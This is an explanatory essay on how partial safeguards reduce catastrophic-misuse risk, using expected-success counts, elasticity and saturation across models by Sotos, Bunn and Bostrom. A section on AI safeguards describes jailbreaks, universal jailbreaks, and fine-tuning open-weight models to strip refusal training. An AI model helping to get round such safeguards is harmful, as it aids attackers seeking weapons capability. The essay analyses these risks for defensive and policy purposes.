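# When partial reductions in bad actors fail to reduce catastrophic risk proportionally

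## What it means for risk to fall in proportion

Catastrophic misuse is deliberate harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic started on purpose or an attack that disables a country's power grid. Nearly every defence against it is partial. Police catch only some plotters, and a company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model blocks only some of the people who ask the model for help with a weapon. If a safeguard stops half of all would-be attackers, the risk from some threats falls in proportion, which means it also falls by half. The risk from other threats hardly changes or almost disappears. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) suggests in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut one kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

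Risk falls in proportion when a safeguard reduces it by the same percentage as it reduces the number of attackers. Whether this happens depends on how many attackers there are, how likely each is to succeed, and whether one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. It also depends on how risk is defined.

### Actors, attempts and successes

An actor is a person, group or state that might try to cause a catastrophe. An attempt is one serious effort by an actor to do so, and a success is an attempt that works. What counts as serious is a convention. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch how a developer could argue that its AI assistant poses little risk. They count an attempt only when a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on it. A looser convention would add many half-hearted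 attempts and lower the success rate, but the number of successes would stay about the same.

The expected number of successes in a period, written λ (lambda), is the number of actors multiplied by each one's chance of trying and succeeding. If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 20 chance of making an attempt in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of working, then λ = 1,000 × 1/20 × 1/500 = 0.1, or one success every ten years on average. These numbers are invented, but risk analysts build real estimates in much the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt works, and the damage from each success. It separates the first two because an AI model can increase the number of actors by giving more people a reason to attack, and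 the number of attempts by letting each attacker work faster.

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success that comes from using an AI model. If a model raises the chance in the example from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250 for everyone, λ doubles to 0.2. Some analysts use the word more broadly. Clymer and colleagues, for example, use it for the estimated total risk with the assistant on the market minus the risk without it. This broader sense also counts risk from people who would not have tried without the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, gives the broader sense some support. In its nine models of cyberattack, AI added to risk through all four factors, and none dominated.

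A safeguard on an AI model can remove only the risk that the model adds, not the risk that existed before it. Suppose the safeguard denies the model to half of the 1,000 actors, who then go back to their old 1 in 500 chance. λ falls from 0.2 to 0.15. That halves the risk the model added but cuts the total by a quarter, so a developer and a public health agency could quote different percentages for the same safeguard and both be correct.

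### Three measures of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Several quantities fit that definition, and three of them matter here.

One measure of risk is λ, the expected number of catastrophes per year. Aviation rules use this kind of measure. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. An expected number has no upper limit, so with enough capable attackers, λ could be 2 or 50.

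Another measure of risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe within a stated period. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, and it can be interpreted only if the period is known, since a 10 per cent chance each year grows to about 65 per cent over ten years if the years are independent. Bostrom uses this measure when he asks whether a technology would make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely".

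Expected harm is the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Clymer and colleagues set their safety threshold in terms of expected harm and suggest measuring it in yearly deaths or financial damage. A guaranteed loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million have the same expected harm, though few governments would prepare for them in the same way. To help distinguish such cases, Murray and colleagues designed their method to also give the probability that a year's damage exceeds a given sum.

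The three measures can respond differently to the same safeguard. Suppose four identical actors each have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding this year, regardless of whether the others succeed. The expected number of successes is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 16, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 15 in 16, about 94 per cent. If a safeguard stops two of them, the expected number of successes halves to 1. But the chance that the remaining two both fail is 1 in 4, so the probability of at least one success falls by only a fifth, to 75 per cent.

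The same arithmetic with much weaker actors, each with a 1 per cent chance, gives a different result.

| Chance of success per actor | Number of actors | Expected successes (λ) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 93.75% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.04 | 3.94% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 1.99% |

Both measures fall by about half in the lower half of the table because successes rarely overlap there. When success is rare, two actors almost never succeed in the same year, so nearly every success that a safeguard prevents would have been the only one. If each actor is likely to succeed, several often do so in the same year, and stopping one leaves another to cause the catastrophe anyway. In the extreme case, called saturation, a catastrophe is so likely that removing some actors barely changes its probability.

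### Elasticity

Economists have a convenient number for relationships of this kind. The elasticity of risk with respect to some input, such as the number of actors, is the percentage fall in risk for a 1 per cent fall in that input:

elasticity = (percentage change in risk) ÷ (percentage change in the input)

For very small changes, the elasticity of risk is (dR/dx) × (x/R), where R is the risk and x is the input. An elasticity of 1 means that risk falls in proportion to the input. Below 1, a cut in the input reduces risk by a smaller percentage than the cut itself, and above 1, by a larger one.

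Crime and imprisonment provide an example of an elasticity below 1. In comparing prisons with preschool programmes as ways to reduce crime, the legal scholars Donohue and Siegelman assumed that the elasticity of crime with respect to incarceration was 0.15 in size. More imprisonment means less crime, so 10 per cent more prisoners would reduce crime by about 1.5 per cent. This figure should not be treated as fixed. The US National Academies point out that the rate of imprisonment results from policies about whom to lock up and for how long. A policy aimed at people who commit crimes at a high rate may have a very large effect, and another policy may have none. The elasticity therefore depends on how a reduction is made as well as on what is being reduced.

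*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm in which the elasticity is exactly 1. For each kind of attack, the formula multiplies the volume of attacks by the chance that an attack works, the harm per successful attack, and a factor for how openly the developer releases the model. It then adds up the results. If the volume of every kind of attack halves and nothing else changes, expected harm also halves. This follows from the multiplication and is not evidence that real threats behave the same way.

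According to the World Health Organization's *Road traffic injuries*, every 1 per cent increase in mean speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4 per cent, an elasticity of 4. The risk of some attacks may also change more than proportionally. If a plot needs two particular kinds of expert to find each other, removing half of each kind leaves a quarter of the possible pairs.

Elasticity describes small changes, but halving an input is a large change. If the elasticity stayed constant, halving the input would multiply the risk by one half raised to the power of the elasticity. About 90 per cent of the risk would remain with an elasticity of 0.15, half with an elasticity of 1, and only about 6 per cent with an elasticity of 4. But elasticity rarely stays constant. In the example above, going from four strong actors to two cut the probability of a catastrophe by a fifth. Going from two to one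 would cut it by a third, from 75 to 50 per cent, and stopping the last actor would remove it entirely.

### Harm that adds up, and harm that one success completes

Most fraud does cumulative harm. A thousand fraudsters who each steal $20,000 a year cost their victims $20 million, and if the police stop 500 typical ones, the loss falls to $10 million. Each theft harms a different person, and the remaining fraudsters do not steal more to make up for those who were stopped, though they might if victims were scarce and fraudsters competed for them. For harm like this, the expected number of successful crimes is the right measure of risk, and a safeguard that stops half of the offenders prevents half of the harm.

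A pandemic is different because the pathogen spreads on its own. One release may be enough to reach most of the world, and a second release of the same pathogen a month later would add little, so the harm depends mainly on whether at least one actor succeeds. In the earlier example, four actors each have a 50 per cent chance of success. If each success kills a different 1,000 people, stopping two actors cuts expected deaths from 2,000 to 1,000. If instead the first success kills a million people and later ones add nothing, stopping two actors cuts expected deaths from 937,500 to 750,000, or by a fifth. Expected harm is proportional to the expected number of successes in the first case and to the probability of at least one success in the second.

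A formula that multiplies volume by harm per success can therefore overstate the harm from the worst events. With λ at 2, it would count the end of civilization twice. The error is negligible when successes are very rare, which is one reason such formulas remain useful, but it grows as successes become more likely.

Bostrom makes a related distinction between technologies that let one person or a small group cause mass destruction and technologies that tempt very many people into slightly damaging acts. As an example of the second kind, he describes a private action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half of the world's population takes it. Each act adds to the harm, but the devastation occurs only once half the population has acted. Halving the share of people who take the action from 60 to 30 per cent would therefore prevent the devastation, but halving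 it from 100 to 50 per cent would not.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and access controls

AI developers rely on several partial safeguards at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse, in which a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The plan is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, make that training hard to get around, monitor use, and limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users.

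A refusal occurs when a model declines a harmful request, as its developers intended. They train it to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline, then rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists as a basic weakness that this training changes how the model responds on the surface but not its underlying capability.

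A jailbreak is an input that gives access to that capability by getting the model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. The most serious kind, the universal jailbreak, works on nearly all such requests. Clymer and colleagues define it as an automatic or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into an input that elicits the answer an unrestricted model would have given. To resist jailbreaks, developers screen the model's inputs and outputs with separate programs, pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks, and retrain the system against the ones found. Resistance is a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is the time an attacker must spend to get a harmful request answered.

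Access controls determine who may use a model or a capability. A developer can verify users' identities, release a new model first to a small group of known researchers, or ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can pass verification with stolen identities and that the checks may shut out legitimate users who wish to stay anonymous.

These safeguards act on different parts of λ. Access controls reduce the number of actors who can use the model, while refusals and jailbreak resistance reduce the help that each remaining user gets. None of them acts on catastrophes directly. A refusal rate measures the share of requests refused, so it is an indirect measure of how many actors are stopped and an even less direct measure of how many succeed.

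### Why open-weight models escape most safeguards

All of this works best when the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter an open-weight model, because its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are public. A developer that publishes the weights therefore gives up control of the interface between the user and the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how people use a model all depend on that control.

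Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are copied, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Not every attacker needs the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for others to download. The difficulty an average attacker would have removing a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers it stops.

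Publication is also permanent. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated actor can still find a copy someone else has saved. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem. A developer can delay publication. Before the Chinese company Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, it let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access in steps.

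Careful choice of training data is the safeguard that lasts best after a model is released. According to Tse and colleagues, models that never saw hazardous material in training resist later tampering far better than models whose developers tried to patch them afterwards, because there is no hidden capability to restore. But a user who has the missing information can still give it to the model.

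## Many independent actors, any one of whom is enough

When one success is enough for a catastrophe, as with a pandemic, the earlier calculation for four actors extends to any number of them.

### The at-least-one formula

Suppose that N actors each have the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in a given period. This chance covers both whether an actor tries and whether the attempt works. If the actors are independent, meaning that one actor's result does not change the odds for any other, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

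P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A simpler version works when p is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and for small p every term after the first is negligible. So (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. Np is the expected number of successes, λ, which gives:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)

With 200 actors who each have a 1 per cent chance, λ is 2. The exact formula gives a risk of 86.6 per cent, and the approximation gives 86.5 per cent. The approximation is poor when there are only a few actors who each have a high chance. The four actors in the earlier example also have a λ of 2, but their true risk is about 94 per cent.

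In the simpler formula, the risk depends only on the product of N and p. Ten thousand actors who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success pose the same risk as a million actors who each have a 1 in a million chance. Turning away half of the actors therefore has the same effect as halving every actor's chance of success.

### How saturation sets in

The elasticity of P with respect to λ follows from the simpler formula. The slope of P is e^(−λ), and multiplying it by λ/P gives:

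elasticity = λ ÷ (e^λ − 1)

When λ is close to zero, e^λ − 1 is almost equal to λ, so the elasticity is almost 1 and risk falls almost in proportion to the number of actors. As λ grows, the denominator grows much faster than the numerator, and the elasticity falls towards zero. The elasticity never exceeds 1, so when any one actor is enough, removing typical actors reduces risk at most proportionally.

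For a halving of λ there is an exact expression too: P falls by a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + e^(λ/2)).

| λ | P | Elasticity | P after halving λ | Fall in P | Cut in λ that would halve P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 4.9% | 49% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 0.77 | 22.1% | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.58 | 39.3% | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.16 | 77.7% | 18% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 | 91.8% | 8% | 86% |
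| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 93% |

The benefit of removing actors shrinks gradually as the expected number of successes, λ, rises. At one expected success, halving the number of actors still cuts the risk by more than a third. At ten, it does almost nothing, and a government would have to stop 93 per cent of the actors to halve the risk. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of actors might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If λ were known, those figures would correspond to about six and four and a half expected successes, respectively.

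Safeguards that look useless separately can be effective together. Suppose λ is 10 and four safeguards each halve it. The first cuts the probability of a catastrophe by less than 1 per cent, and the next three cut the remaining probability by 8, 22 and 35 per cent in turn. Together they reduce it from near certainty to about 46 per cent. Someone who tested each safeguard alone, with λ starting at 10, would see a reduction of less than 1 per cent each time and reject all four.

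How effective a safeguard looks also depends on the measure used. Halving λ from 10 to 5 cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 0.7 per cent, but it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.0045 to 0.67 per cent, which is 148 times as high. Both figures are correct, but promoting the safeguard with the second would be misleading, because catastrophe remains almost certain.

### How long a civilization lasts

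Two astrobiology papers apply this reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations when so many places seem suitable for one. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that every civilization able to build spacecraft soon learns to engineer its own genetics, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

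Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, generalized Cooper's idea into a model with two constant parameters: the number of people able to end a civilization, N, and the probability that each of them does so in a given year, p. Over T years, λ is N × p × T, and the probability that the civilization has ended is 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Sotos estimated the first parameter for Earth using PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and arrived at about 180,000 capable people. This figure is rough, since someone can publish on biotechnology without being able to end civilization. The second parameter is much harder to estimate, but even with optimistic values for it, Sotos found that human civilization had a median survival time of decades to centuries, meaning a 50 per cent chance of ending within that time.

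To see where such figures come from, suppose for illustration that each of the 180,000 has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilization. The expected number of successes is then 0.018 per year, or one every 56 years on average. The median survival time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.018, or about 39 years. If each person's chance were 1 in 100 million, the median would be about 385 years. To hold the risk to 1 per cent per century, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 1.8 billion per year.

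Suppose a safeguard removes half of the 180,000, chosen at random. The median survival time doubles, from 39 to 77 years. How much the probability of catastrophe falls depends on the length of the period.

| Period | Risk with 180,000 actors | Risk with 90,000 actors | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 10 years | 16% | 9% | 48% |
| 50 years | 59% | 36% | 39% |
| 100 years | 83% | 59% | 29% |
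| 500 years | 99.99% | 98.9% | 1% |

The same safeguard therefore reduces the probability of catastrophe proportionally over a year but barely reduces it over five centuries. The average wait for a catastrophe is 1/(Np), so halving the number of actors still doubles the average wait, however many actors there were at the start. But as long as any actors remain and the rate stays constant, the eventual probability of catastrophe is 100 per cent.

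Sotos's solution to the Fermi paradox relies on catastrophe eventually being certain. If half of all civilizations end in each median survival time, only one in 10^24 is left after 80 such periods. Halving the number of dangerous people everywhere would leave one in 10^12 after the same number of years, which is a trillion times as many but still almost none.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone develops a permanent defence, such as a vaccine that works against any engineered virus. With 180,000 actors, the probability that the catastrophe comes before the defence is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.02), or 47 per cent. With 90,000, it is 31 per cent. Halving the number of actors now reduces the eventual risk by about a third, whereas with no chance of a defence it would not reduce it at all.

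### When the number of actors grows

The number of people able to cause a catastrophe may well grow when a technology is advancing quickly. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) argue in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* that more people can obtain dangerous technology as it gets cheaper, so they let the number of actors grow exponentially. In their model, the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings of that number. Making each actor ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe delays this rise by only about five years.

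Exponential growth soon replaces the actors a safeguard removes. If their number doubles every two years, halving it adds about one doubling time, or roughly two years, to the median survival time. In the example above, the median would be 7.7 years with 180,000 actors at the start and 9.6 years with 90,000. When the number stayed constant, the same halving added 39 years. Delay is therefore proportional to the reduction only if the number of actors is not growing. Under steady growth, a safeguard would have to become stricter every year to keep λ constant.

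Shovelain and Turchin describe a doubling time of two years, but the curve they plot doubles about every 1.4 years. With a two-year doubling time, a tenfold reduction would delay the risk by between six and seven years. They also infer the growth in dangerous actors mainly from the falling price of equipment, but cheaper equipment does not supply skill or motive. They note that a smaller catastrophe could slow this growth by halting technological progress before a larger one became possible.

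### When actors are not independent

The formula also requires that actors succeed or fail independently. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a worldwide database of attacks to estimate that the probability of at least one attack since 1968 as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 was between 11 and 35 per cent. If such attacks were independent, λ would be between 0.12 and 0.43, low enough that halving it would cut the risk by 45 to 49 per cent.

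But terrorist attacks come in clusters. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) cites research that models them well as a self-exciting process, in which each attack temporarily makes others more likely. Clustering lowers the probability of at least one success for a given λ, because more of the successes occur together. Suppose that λ is 3, but that half of the expected successes are triggered by earlier ones. Only the other half can start a cluster, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the actors were independent. Halving the number of successes that start clusters would then cut the risk by 32 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

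Differences between actors make the formula much less inaccurate, as long as the differences are known. Suppose that 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and ten better-equipped actors each have a 1 in 50 chance. The first group adds 1 to λ and the second adds 0.2, so λ is 1.2. The simpler formula then gives a 69.9 per cent chance that at least one actor succeeds. Multiplying all 1,010 chances of failure and subtracting the result from 1 gives 70.0 per cent.

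Uncertainty that applies to every actor at once has a much larger effect. Suppose nobody knows whether a new technology allows a lone actor to cause a catastrophe. There is a 50 per cent chance that it does, in which case λ is 6, and a 50 per cent chance that it does not, in which case λ is 0. The risk is about 50 per cent, because a catastrophe is almost certain if λ is 6 and impossible if it is 0. Putting the average λ of 3 into the formula would wrongly give 95 per cent. Halving the number of actors reduces the risk only to 47.5 per cent, a relative cut of 5 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if λ were known to be 3.

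In explaining an argument by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about the Fermi paradox, the blog Slate Star Codex illustrates the same error with a coin toss. If a coin toss decided between ten billion alien civilizations and none, the average would be five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none. The average doesn't show the chance of few or none, which is what matters.

Analysts can avoid the error by calculating the risk separately for each possibility and then averaging the risks, not the values of λ. This is a simple case of a technique described in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which uses a chain of conditional probabilities to represent how events depend on one another. Shared uncertainty also lets analysts learn from experience. If they knew p, a quiet decade would not change their estimate of the risk in the next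 one. In the example with the new technology, a period without a catastrophe would reduce the probability that the technology is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

### Two groups instead of 180,000 people

Few groups have ever tried to obtain a nuclear weapon, so models of nuclear terrorism use much smaller numbers. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts per year. Each attempt takes one of four routes, and each route has its own chance of success.

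| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of acquisition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20. A group that has acquired what it wanted must still produce a working weapon, with a chance of 0.4, and deliver and detonate it, with a chance of 0.7. The probability that an attempt ends in a nuclear attack is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. Bunn then applies the at-least-one formula, with attempts in place of actors:

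annual risk = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

An exponent of 0.6 attempts is unusual but harmless. If we treat the two groups separately, each with a 30 per cent chance of making one attempt per year, the result over ten years is 28.7 per cent.

Bunn uses the model to compare policies, including a counterterrorism effort that eliminates 20 per cent of the groups and makes the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed. The number of groups falls from 2 to 1.6, which makes sense as an average, and attempts fall from 0.6 to 0.48 per year. Bunn reports that this "only modestly successful" policy cuts the ten-year risk threefold, from 29 to 9.4 per cent.

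This result comes from an arithmetical mistake. To find the new chance of success per attempt, Bunn multiplies 0.034 by 0.6. But 0.034 is the annual risk, which already allows for there being only 0.6 attempts per year. The chance per attempt was 0.056. With the right figure, the calculation runs as follows:

chance of success per attempt = 0.056 × 0.6 = 0.0336

annual risk = 1 − (1 − 0.0336)^0.48 = 0.0163

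ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − 0.0163)^10 = 0.15

The policy cuts λ by 52 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of it remains, and cuts the ten-year risk by 48 per cent. The fall in risk is close to proportional because λ over the decade is only about a third.

The correction changes how the counterterrorism policy compares with better security at nuclear sites. In Bunn's example, better security halves the chance that a theft succeeds, makes black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to succeed and deters a fifth of attempts. Bunn gives a ten-year risk of 14 per cent for this policy, which matches the inputs. The counterterrorism policy looks clearly better at its printed figure of 9.4 per cent, but the two are almost equal once the mistake is corrected. Bunn recommends both kinds of policy, and favours security upgrades partly because the least secure facilities account for most of the risk of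 theft.

In a note, Bunn observes that the result is somewhat less sensitive to the number of groups than to their chance of success, though the difference is tiny with these inputs. Halving the number of groups lowers the ten-year risk to 15.9 per cent, and halving the chance that an attempt succeeds lowers it to 15.7 per cent. More importantly, counting eliminated groups can understate what a policy achieves. Bunn suggests that tackling the causes of terrorism might have left Osama bin Laden still seeking a nuclear weapon but less able to recruit and raise money.

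Bunn's model and Sotos's use the same formula, and the length of the period affects the result as much as the threat being modelled. Over a century, Bunn's inputs give a λ of about 3.5 and a risk of 97 per cent. Halving the number of groups would reduce that risk by only 15 per cent.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Bunn's inputs are very uncertain, and he invites readers to substitute their own. In 2006 the public record contained between three and six attempts over 15 years. If those were the only attempts, and there were two groups for most of that time, each group had a 10 to 20 per cent chance per year of making an attempt. Bunn's 30 per cent is reasonable only if many attempts went undetected.

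Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, go further and argue that nobody can meaningfully put a number on this risk. They borrow John Adams's term "virtual risk", which he uses for dangers that people can neither perceive directly nor measure scientifically. There have been no nuclear terrorist attacks to count, so analysts have to extrapolate from similar events, which Downes and Hobbs think are too few and too different. For example, Bunn's figures for the black market rest largely on two groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which managed to buy nuclear material.

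Past frequencies would be an unreliable guide even with more data. In an example from the response to Clauset and Woodard, a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no US presidents to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three.

Downes and Hobbs also object that models like Bunn's treat terrorists' behaviour as a fixed input. Engineers developed this kind of model for machines, whose parts fail at stable rates. Terrorists respond to defences, so an analysis should work out their choices rather than assume them. Bunn recognizes that they adapt, but has to assume how they will respond. In the security example, the ten-year risk is 14 per cent on the assumption that the upgrades discourage a fifth of attempts. It would be 17 per cent if the groups ignored the upgrades, and 20 per cent if they made a fifth more attempts to compensate.

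Even so, Downes and Hobbs think such models are useful, because breaking a large question into smaller ones shows experts where they disagree and what further research might settle. In the National Academies' earlier volume of the same title (2023), the committee reached a similar view. It found little direct evidence for estimating the overall probability of nuclear terrorism, but considered risk analysis valuable for comparing options and for narrower questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing picks up radiation.

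The effect of removing half the groups is a narrower and less uncertain question than the risk of nuclear terrorism itself. According to Downes and Hobbs, estimates of the annual risk range from 1 in 3 billion, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than 1 in 2, by Graham Allison, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. Bunn, however, lists Allison's estimate as the risk over a decade. A 50 per cent risk per decade is about 7 per cent per year, which narrows the gap to eight orders of magnitude.

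Over ten years, λ is about 3 in a billion on Mueller's estimate and 0.69 on Allison's, if Allison's figure covers the whole decade. If the remaining groups behaved as before, halving their number would cut the ten-year risk by 50 per cent on Mueller's estimate and by 41 per cent on Allison's. People with very different estimates of the danger should therefore nearly agree on the percentage by which this would reduce it. If Allison's figure were annual, λ over the decade would be almost 7, and halving the number of groups would cut the risk by only 3 per cent.

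Allison and Mueller would still disagree about whether the policy was worth its cost. Halving the number of groups would lower the ten-year risk by 21 percentage points on Allison's estimate and by less than 2 in a billion on Mueller's.

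## Not knowing how many actors it would take

The at-least-one formula works when a single success is enough for a catastrophe. We don't know whether one would be enough with a technology that nobody has invented yet. One invention might let a single person kill billions, and another might do as much damage only if hundreds of people used it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He bases this estimate on uncertainty about how many attackers a catastrophe would take, not on saturation.

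### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom begins with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have made one from a battery, metal and glass. Szilard might have kept the idea secret, but other physicists would soon have had it too, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom concludes that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

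Such people belong to the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom's name for actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He has no data behind this figure, but he reasons that in a population so large and varied, a few people will be willing to do almost anything.

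A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the residual makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, given how little states can now do to stop individuals. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

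The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to devastate civilization. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people can finish a weapon in a year. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one team is enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, no single bomb would devastate civilization, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating.

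### The halving argument

The number of successful attackers needed therefore varies enormously from one technology to another. Bostrom next assumes that nobody knows where in this range a new technology would fall. If an invention lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 1.2 billion people would take about 1,200 attackers in the first case, 120 in the second, 12 in the third, 2 in the fourth and one in the last.

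His last premise is that the residual is large compared with most of these numbers. Halving it prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between half the residual and all of it. If 1,000 people would attack, halving that number makes no difference, because 1,000 and 500 are each enough in every case but the mildest. If 200 people would attack, a cut to 100 makes a difference only in the case that takes 120.

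Bostrom does not show how he gets from these premises to 5 or 10 per cent. The following calculation is a reconstruction. Let N be the size of the residual, and suppose for now that every member attacks and succeeds. A Type-1 vulnerability exists only if the residual is large enough, so the number needed lies somewhere between 1 and N. If it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every doubling is equally likely: the number is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 500 and 1,000. Halving the residual removes only the last doubling, so the risk falls by this fraction:

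fall in risk = log 2 ÷ log N

There are about ten doublings between 1 and 1,000, so halving a residual of 1,000 people cuts the risk by 10 per cent. There are about twenty between 1 and a million, so halving a residual of a million cuts it by 5 per cent. Bostrom's range therefore fits a residual of between a thousand and a million people.

To halve the risk, a government would have to remove half of the doublings, which means cutting the residual to its square root.

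| Size of residual | Fall in risk from halving it | Number left when the risk has halved | Share removed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 32 | 97% |
| 8,000 | 7.7% | 89 | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 99.9% |

For small changes, the elasticity is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 0.11 for a residual of 8,000.

Under saturation, the first halving of the number of bad actors reduces risk the least. But when the probability for the number of actors needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every halving removes the same number of percentage points. Starting from 8,000 people, the first and fourth halvings each remove 7.7 percentage points of the original risk. Early halvings therefore do reduce risk, but later ones don't bring a sudden improvement until very few people are left.

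### Why a logarithmic scale?

The result depends heavily on how likely it is that one person is enough. Bostrom notes that when one person is enough, shrinking the residual does not lower the risk unless it shrinks to zero. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one person is enough, and the other 50 per cent is spread on a logarithmic scale as before. Halving a residual of 8,000 then cuts the risk by 3.9 per cent instead of 7.7, and a government would have to remove all but one of the 8,000 to halve the risk.

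If the spread is instead even on an ordinary scale, so that every number from 1 to 8,000 is equally likely, halving the residual halves the risk. This assumption is much less neutral than it looks, because it implies a 90 per cent chance that devastation takes more than 800 attackers and only a 1 in 8,000 chance that it takes one.

Spreading probability evenly over the number of attackers needed also conflicts with an equally natural assumption, which is to spread it evenly over the deaths per attacker, from one million to 8 billion. Most of that range lies above 1.2 billion, so there would be an 85 per cent chance that one attacker is enough, and halving the residual would achieve very little. Two analysts who both claimed ignorance would therefore disagree completely about the policy. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, because an even spread of deaths per attacker is also an even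 spread of the number needed, until one attacker is enough. This is a good reason for Bostrom's choice, which he defends only as arguable.

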